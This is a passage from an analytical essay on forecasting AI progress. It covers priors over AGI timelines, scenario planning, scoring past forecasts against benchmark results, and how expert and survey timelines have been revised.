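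A trial could be a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far, rather than a year. If that computing power grows 125-fold by 2030, there would be about 485 trials, each a chance of success, in a few years. With his central inputs, Davidson gets a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he defines trials by calendar years, 8% by researchers' total working time and 15% by computing power. His overall estimate, which also allows for AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

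A commenter quoted in the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calls the framework useless because a "first trial" of building AGI isn't a clear event with a sensible probability. Davidson replies to this kind of objection that the trials are a way to produce a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, and don't have to be real. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and their yearly probabilities of AGI after a few decades were within a factor of two of his own.

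That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the framework still omits most of what we know, including how capable current systems are and how fast they are improving. Davidson intended it only as a starting point for further evidence. His 20% probability of AGI by 2100 is far below the median LEAP expert's 80%, although the two used different definitions of AGI. A forecaster who knows about a 16-hour time horizon should adjust the framework's estimate to account for it.

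The framework is more useful for testing the argument from failed predictions. If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1 in 300, it falls only to 1 in 370 after 70 years of failure. A very low forecast for the next decade must therefore come mostly from an initial belief that AGI would take centuries, which seven decades without AGI do little to support.

### Declaring no default

Governments often avoid choosing a default pace by describing several futures without saying which is most likely. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five scenarios. Progress slows in two, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. The scenarios also differ in matters such as security, job losses and international cooperation. They leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them.

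The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible, and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. It projects that if the current rate continues, AI could by 2030 complete software tasks that take engineers several days. That projection already looks cautious, since the 80% time horizon would exceed 200 hours by the start of 2030 even if it doubled only every seven months from May 2026.

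Describing several futures works well when one policy is good in all of them. Better monitoring of AI systems, for example, is probably worth having whether progress is fast or slow. But suppose a £10 million programme would save £100 million if AI progress accelerates sharply and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth the money only if the chance of sharp acceleration is above 10%, and the Government Office for Science puts such estimates outside its scope. An official could get 20% by treating the five scenarios as equally likely, or 33% by treating the three rates of progress as equally likely, but neither number would be based on evidence about AI.

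Scenario sets can also contain a default that readers overlook. Even the lowest capability score in the UK set describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so the set has no scenario in which capability stays constant. The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the scenarios, taking high capability as its baseline and using only the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates. That is sensible for finding weaknesses in the health service's plans, but it doesn't show that high capability is likely.

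### How to state a default

To make a default useful, the people proposing it should state the outcome and date, and whether it concerns capability or effects. They should also give the reference class or trend behind it and explain why they prefer that one to the obvious alternatives. If the default assumes that nothing unusual will happen, they should state what stays constant. If they chose it for planning, they should separately state how likely they actually think it is.

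A default assumption also needs a condition that would overturn it, preferably one that can occur early enough to be useful. The arrival of strong AGI would refute the normal-technology view, but too late for anyone to prepare. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This earlier test has a date, but people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general". Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting contests can test the first prediction quite cleanly.

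Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. If the length of projects AI can complete with 80% success doubles every four months, it would reach two weeks (80 working hours) around the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach that length in early 2029. The research condition is harder to check because AI companies hold most of the evidence.

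A complete default about capability might read: "The 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks will double more slowly than every seven months, because the easiest gains from extra computing power are over. I will drop this assumption if the horizon exceeds 10 hours by May 2027." Starting from 3.1 hours, the horizon would reach 10 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and 25 hours if it doubled every four. Someone who expects the trend to continue could use the same threshold and drop their default if the horizon is still below 10 hours on that date. Both would need to agree in advance on tasks long enough to measure the result.

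## Scoring forecasts against what happened

A rule such as "drop this assumption if the horizon exceeds 10 hours by May 2027" has only two possible results. Most surveys instead ask for quantiles, and scoring those requires measuring how far each one was from the outcome.

### Pinball loss

The usual measure is the pinball loss, which extends the penalty described earlier for the 25% quantile to any quantile. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the outcome will fall below *q* with probability *τ*, and the outcome is *y*. Her loss is *τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is below.

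Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* provides a real example. MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, and Metaculus users forecast the best score any AI system would have achieved by the end of June 2023. The outcome was 69.6%, which was below all three of the community's quantiles:

| Quantile | Forecast | Too high by | Weight | Loss |
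|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70.71 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 76.30 | 6.70 | 0.50 | 3.35 |
| 75% | 79.53 | 9.93 | 0.25 | 2.48 |

The average loss is 2.2 points. A more cautious forecaster might have given 50%, 65% and 80%. Her range contains the outcome and her median is closer to it, but the pinball loss penalises vague forecasts as well as wrong ones. Her average loss is 3.3 points, mostly because her 25% quantile is almost 20 points below the outcome.

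A loss in percentage points can't be added to one in hours or dollars. One solution is to divide each loss by the loss a simple rule would have had on the same question. The record on MATH was 50.3% in mid-2022, so someone who expected no change and gave 50.3% for every quantile would have had an average loss of 9.65 points. The community's loss was 23% of that.

### The surprises of 2022 to 2025

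The MATH question came from forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began in 2021. He paid superforecasters on the platform Hypermind to make the forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they predicted a record score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many of them thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual record by that date was about 50%.

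Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. The MATH result was slightly below his median, so he slightly overestimated progress on that benchmark, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites both forecasts as underestimates. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were the best calibrated that year, and that the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress the most. Two benchmarks are a weak basis for ranking forecasters, and Hypermind's worst miss was on only one of them, MMLU.

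In the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked users to forecast the record as of the start of 2025. The community forecast of 95% was close to the outcome of 94.8%, but users could revise their forecasts until the question closed, so the match isn't evidence that they foresaw the result in 2021.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger test. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

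| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were better than these numbers suggest. If the benchmark figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, as seems likely, the MATH result was at the experts' 79th percentile. Well-calibrated forecasters would see results at or above that percentile on about one question in five. The superforecasters' figure for MATH corresponds to the 91st percentile, and both groups' forecasts for the Olympiad were much worse.

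Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about progress. AI systems solved five of the six problems, but those five happened to be no harder than problems they could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. A less favorable set of problems could therefore have delayed the gold medal, though probably not for long, since several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

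Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median showed no clear advantage over continuing the trend.

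Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject as well as knowledge of it.

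### One year and seven intervals

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began collecting forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were mostly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI scored the forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which are ranges that should contain the outcome about 80% of the time if people judge their own uncertainty well.

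| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
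| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

About 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal. But those intervals concern only seven outcomes, and a single surprise can make dozens of people miss at once, as happened on the revenue question. Fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have been the more careful ones.

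The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost perfect partly by luck, because two groups of respondents erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median of these early respondents was about 30 points too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

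On revenue, the survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8.

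Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It also dropped persuasion from its framework, so the forecasts for that rating could not be scored.

These forecasters followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly, so their good record in forecasting benchmarks doesn't show that AI researchers in general would have done as well. The record also doesn't support the earliest dates for HLMI. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, although the difference could easily be chance.

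### Why slow forecasts fail first

Many forecasts about AI concern the best score any system will have achieved by some date. That record can't fall, so once it passes someone's forecast for 2030, we know the forecast was too low. If the record is still below the forecast, nobody can call the forecast right or too high until the end of 2030, because a new system could raise the record at any time.

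Reviews carried out before the deadline will find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if the forecasters are unbiased, because a forecast can't be shown to be too fast until its deadline. Suppose a panel makes 20 median forecasts for 2030, of which ten will turn out too low and ten too high. A reviewer in 2027 might find that AI had already passed four of them, and would report four forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast. To avoid this, reviewers can score only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, or at least report how many of the others are still open.

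An outcome that passes a forecaster's median also isn't proof of poor judgement, since good forecasters expect this to happen half the time. The size of the error matters more, and so does whether the same people keep missing in the same direction.

Readers often find an error easier to understand in years. If AI passes the level forecast for the end of 2030 in September 2026, the forecast was at least four years and three months too late. The size of an error in years depends heavily on the speed of progress. FrontierMath scores rose by about 53 points in the first nine months of 2026, so an error of 20 points equaled between three and four months of progress. At the pace LEAP's median expert had expected, roughly ten points a year, the same error would have equaled about two years. A review should give the error in both points and years.

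### LEAP's early results

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts over the previous 18 months. He had access to the questions because he is a LEAP panellist, but he was also scoring himself. He concludes that almost everyone except the company leaders expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

Todd's best evidence comes from FrontierMath. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP forecast a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and Todd reports that the record had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had given a median of 90% or more, so at least three-quarters of the forecasts were already too low. The loss on the group's median forecast will be at least 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 points. Todd also counts his own 2030 forecast of 97% as more than three years late, but the record is still below that.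 His forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was clearly too low.

Some people did much better. In mid-2025, traders using play money on a market titled *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put the chance of reaching that score by the end of 2026 at about 57%. A similar market, *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, stood at only 41% that autumn, but both forecasts were far more optimistic than the LEAP median.

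LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, provides weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 on the hardest category. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute says the question will resolve at that score or higher. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. He may be using a later set of problems, but the institute's figure is safer. Both scores are far above the forecast for 2026.

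However, GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it solved five of 15 problems. A system with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five about 16% of the time. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than those four models combined. The experts were wrong about the record, which is what LEAP asked them to forecast, but 15 problems are too few to measure how much AI had improved at programming.

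Todd also writes that most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April. His own forecast was six hours. The Forecasting Research Institute gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so METR's May result of 3 hours 6 minutes exceeded only the public's. The other two will almost certainly prove too low as well if METR publishes a comparable measurement, because the horizon would reach 6.7 hours by the end of the year even if it doubled only every seven months.

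Forecasts of AI use at work are harder to score. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues had shown the panellists a 2024 baseline of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who answered 4% were predicting that the share would double. If the 5.7% figure is comparable with the revised midpoint, the share rose by about two-fifths. These panellists underestimated the level and overestimated the growth, but the baseline is uncertain enough to account for both errors.

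The evidence on revenue is clearer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says it had passed $100 billion by July. The forecast could still prove too high, but only if revenue fell sharply before the end of the year. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies may have been too optimistic.

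### Research mathematics

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round of ESPAI, points out that respondents expected many milestones within a decade, so later results would show how reliable individual experts were. Those forecasts are hard to score because Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility, and a task can be feasible before any lab tries it. A demonstration before the predicted date can prove that a forecast was too late. If the date passes without one, the task may still have been feasible, so the forecast wasn't necessarily too early.

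In the ESPAI round that began in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. If the solution is correct, the forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd warns that formal validation could take several years, so this result is provisional.

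Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". But the mathematics milestone is only one of dozens in ESPAI, and Todd chose it because the error was so large. Judging the survey fairly would require the results for all the milestones whose dates have passed.

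### What came later than forecast, or not at all

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the economy have been right so far. Todd says that he and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. But many people who expect very fast progress in AI's capabilities made the same forecast, so this result is little help in judging whether progress will be fast or slow. LEAP's forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment runs until the end of 2030, and employment could rise or fall before then.

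At least one company leader has given a date that was, on any ordinary reading, too early. Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. His wording is too vague for a Brier score, but the best 80% time horizon was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026, and people routinely complete much longer tasks. The deadlines for Dario Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 and Sam Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 have not passed.

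Todd judges the leaders less harshly, suggesting that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. That rule may be useful for the near future, but it allows events to take up to three times as long as predicted, so a forecast of AGI in four years would allow for up to 12.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also ran ahead of events, though not on everything. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found, in a result Todd cites, that the world has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between January and November 2028. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. The AI Futures Project describes the scenario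 as its most likely path, but its median dates were later, so a scenario that runs somewhat fast is roughly what it should have expected.

### Do the benchmarks exaggerate the error?

Scoring forecasts only on benchmarks that moved could bias the results. This is a reasonable concern about Todd's review, which reports five of his own LEAP forecasts, although LEAP had asked at least 40 questions by the spring of 2026. It applies less to the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey, because the organisers fixed both lists of questions before anyone knew the results. The organisers could still have favoured benchmarks on which they expected rapid progress, but the forecasters knew which benchmarks they were forecasting and could have allowed for that.

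AI companies also train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI gives this as one reason why respondents expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. However, this was the benchmark on which respondents overestimated the gains. Training for a test is a good reason to doubt that a high score means equal progress on real work, but it does little to excuse a wrong forecast of the score itself.

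Changes to the tests are a more serious problem. Most OSWorld tasks changed in July 2025, and a tenth of them use live data from the web. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the end-of-year result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to 13. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven original tasks. Steinhardt's contest didn't allow calculators on MATH. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%, almost 15 points above the official record. The software that surrounds a model, often called a harness, can therefore affect a score as much as a year of progress.

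FrontierMath had faulty problems as well. Epoch AI's first, cautious estimate was that 10% of the problems had errors, but its corrected version of June 2026 fixed errors in 42% of them. A system can be denied credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. If 30% of the original problems had wrong answer keys, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored at most 70%, and LEAP's median forecast of 75% would have been too high. Corrections may therefore explain part of the jump to 94%. They don't explain the perfect Olympiad scores, so the experts probably did underestimate progress in mathematics, but by less than the raw numbers suggest.

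The remaining objection is that many of these results are not independent. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all concern mathematics, and systems that do well on one tend to do well on the others. If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. That would be very strong evidence against the superforecasters and would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But if a single advance in AI caused all four, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

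The second case is probably closer to the truth. Another mathematics benchmark adds little evidence, but a new round of forecasts adds more because forecasters have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. The Hypermind forecasts were far too low in 2022. Most participants in that year's tournament underestimated progress through 2025, and LEAP's experts then underestimated it for 2026. The AI Digest respondents were the exception, with only two clear underestimates on five benchmarks. Forecasters as a group have repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred, mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

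### Which group did best

These are the cases in which researchers put the same question about AI to several groups:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of the four AI results in the 2022 tournament | 24.6% | 9.7% | – | All four happened |
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
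| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Open |

The public's forecasts were the least accurate. In the 2022 tournament, a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant across all subjects, roughly the difference between the middle of the field and the bottom 3%. On LEAP's questions about AI, the public again expected the least progress.

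Todd's claim that superforecasters underestimated AI the most fits the 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's contests, but not the newer questions about time horizons. By 2026, superforecasters were slightly more optimistic than experts in their forecasts for the end of the year, and they expected the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than experts did. They may have learned from their earlier errors. Time horizons may also suit them, because METR publishes a long, regular trend and superforecasters are used to extending trends.

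The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's summary of a LEAP survey, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on this benchmark by 2028, an earlier date than the median expert gave. Good Judgment, which recruits superforecasters, objects that the full results are very different from what that summary suggests.

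AI may be progressing faster than even the superforecasters expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were likely to rank above superforecasters on one type of question, though the rankings weren't final. In a separate contest on Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events has therefore held so far, but only narrowly.

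Company leaders can't be included in the same ranking because they haven't answered the same questions. Their public forecasts are few and vague, and people are more likely to remember the bold ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for each type of forecaster. If the leaders took part, two years of results would show whether their near-term forecasts are better than those of the experts who doubt them.

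## Revising the view after the scores are in

Most of the forecasts with known results covered three years or less, while the dates people argue about most, such as 2047 for HLMI, are decades away. Someone whose short-range forecast has failed must decide how much to change her long-range one.

### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% credence to a slow account of AI progress and 30% to a fast one. A high benchmark score then comes in, which had a 10% chance under the slow account and a 50% chance under the fast one. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each starting credence by the chance of a high score under that account, then divides by the sum of the two products. Credence in the fast account rises to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 68%. If the score had stayed low, it would have fallen to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9),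 or about 19%.

Three such results would raise the fast account to 98% if they were independent. But if a single advance in AI produced all three, the later two add nothing and she should stay at 68%. Many real cases lie in between. Suppose that after the first high score, each further one has a 60% chance under the slow account and 80% under the fast one:

| High scores so far | Independent | Partly linked | One surprise |
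|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 91% | 74% | 68% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 68% |

Scores on different mathematics benchmarks mostly reflect the same advances, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will become far too confident.

She still has to convert her new credence into a long-range forecast. If the chance of HLMI by 2040 is 10% under the slow account and 70% under the fast one, one high score raises her forecast from 28% to 51%. Her forecasts should hardly move where the two accounts nearly agree. If the chance of annual economic growth above 5% in 2030 is 1% under the slow account and 3% under the fast one, the same high score raises her forecast only from 1.6% to 2.4%.

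Two accounts may also be too few. Suppose she splits the slow account into one in which AI progresses slowly at everything (40%) and one in which it progresses quickly only at tasks a computer can check (30%). The high score has a 10% chance under the first and a 50% chance under the second. The score now raises the fast account from 30% to only 44%, because the benchmark can't distinguish fast progress at everything from fast progress at checkable tasks. Much of the dispute over recent results is about how seriously to take the possibility that progress is fast only at checkable tasks.

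### Accuracy now and views of the distant future

If the best short-range forecasters agreed about the long run, others could adopt their view. To test for such agreement, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

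This is fairly weak evidence that no link exists. The estimates concerned catastrophes, not the speed of AI progress, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Luck also makes real correlations look smaller. If luck explained four-fifths of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 participants.

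The available evidence on AI forecasts doesn't favour either side much. In LEAP's public sample, past accuracy made little difference to forecasts about AI. Sarma and colleagues call extending track records to long-range questions an open problem. For now, the experts' better results on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament are a reason to trust their forecasts for the next benchmark, but a much weaker reason to trust their date for HLMI.

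The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought the event unlikely. Its failure to occur would therefore be only weak evidence for slow progress.

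### How the surveys' dates have moved

The forecast date in a survey can change between rounds because respondents have seen new evidence, because the organisers changed the question, or because different people answered. Only the first kind of change is evidence of how experts respond to events.

ESPAI's forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Portfolio.hu gives 2059 for the 2022 round, but 2060 is better here because Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, use it to compare rounds.) The time between the survey and the forecast date fell from 45 years to 38, then 24, then 18.

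Almost all the movement came after 2022. A change of wording is unlikely to explain it, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. AI Impacts did change the sample, expanding it from two publication venues to six in 2023. ChatGPT also appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which gave respondents good reason to reconsider. If the published answers identify the venue, anyone can estimate the effect of the new venues by recalculating the 2023 date from the original two.

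The move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret because AI Impacts used the same six venues for both rounds. Its analysts excluded some replies in 2024, but according to Portfolio.hu, these came from people invited by mistake. New evidence is therefore the most likely cause of the change, although we can't tell from the survey how many individuals changed their minds.

To show that experts have changed their minds, researchers have to survey the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that this group's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to about 57. The change was not statistically significant in such a small group. A new sample of researchers gave 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated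 for the whole 2016 sample using the same method.

That apparent stability is misleading because researchers in the fresh sample forecast an easier milestone, which covered almost all tasks instead of all of them. If researchers' views had stayed the same, they should have given the easier milestone an earlier date.

The 2019 survey also shows that people can revise short-range forecasts without changing long-range ones. Respondents expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but their forecast for HLMI stayed around 2060. This could be reasonable if they thought language tasks were becoming easier for AI but other tasks were not.

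### LEAP's repeated question and Metaculus

LEAP provides better evidence about individuals, because many of the same people answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10.

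The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys:

| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

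Neither the question nor the sample changed, so these are real revisions. They are small, given that AI passed several of the panel's forecasts for 2026 or later during those nine months. Small revisions may be sensible, since the question is about AI's impact on society and most of the surprises were about its capabilities. People who left the panel could have revised their views differently.

The same survey produced LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI, which is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts gave that condition an 80% chance. The date isn't a revision, because the organisers hadn't published an earlier panel date. When LEAP repeats the question, readers will need to compare both numbers, because the panel could keep the same date while becoming much more confident that AGI will arrive at all.

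Metaculus users revise their forecasts continuously. Their median date for AGI has moved decades earlier since 2020, but their date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. A date can move later without any evidence of a slowdown. Someone who thought the milestone was two years away in both months would have moved her date 11 months later. The median can also change because new users join and others stop updating, even if nobody changes their mind.

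### The AI Futures Project's reversals

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in more detail than most forecasters do. Its scenario *AI 2027* puts an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario was published in April 2025. He still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and other members of the team had later medians.

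If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the rest over later years, her most likely year is 2027 but her median is the end of 2029. Journalists who confuse the two can report a revision that never happened. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), based on a Guardian article, reported that the team had moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland objected that several newspapers had compared old most-likely years with new medians.

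The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, but by less than the headlines suggested. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. The team revised its dates mostly because it had changed its model, not because a prediction had failed. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

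In August 2026 it changed the method again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the milestone required an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028.

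The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A value of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, gives a date of spring 2029, while a value of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives autumn 2027.

Kokotajlo also estimated the date from revenue and from time horizons, and became somewhat more confident because all three methods roughly agreed. But he chose the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The update admits that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing most inputs.

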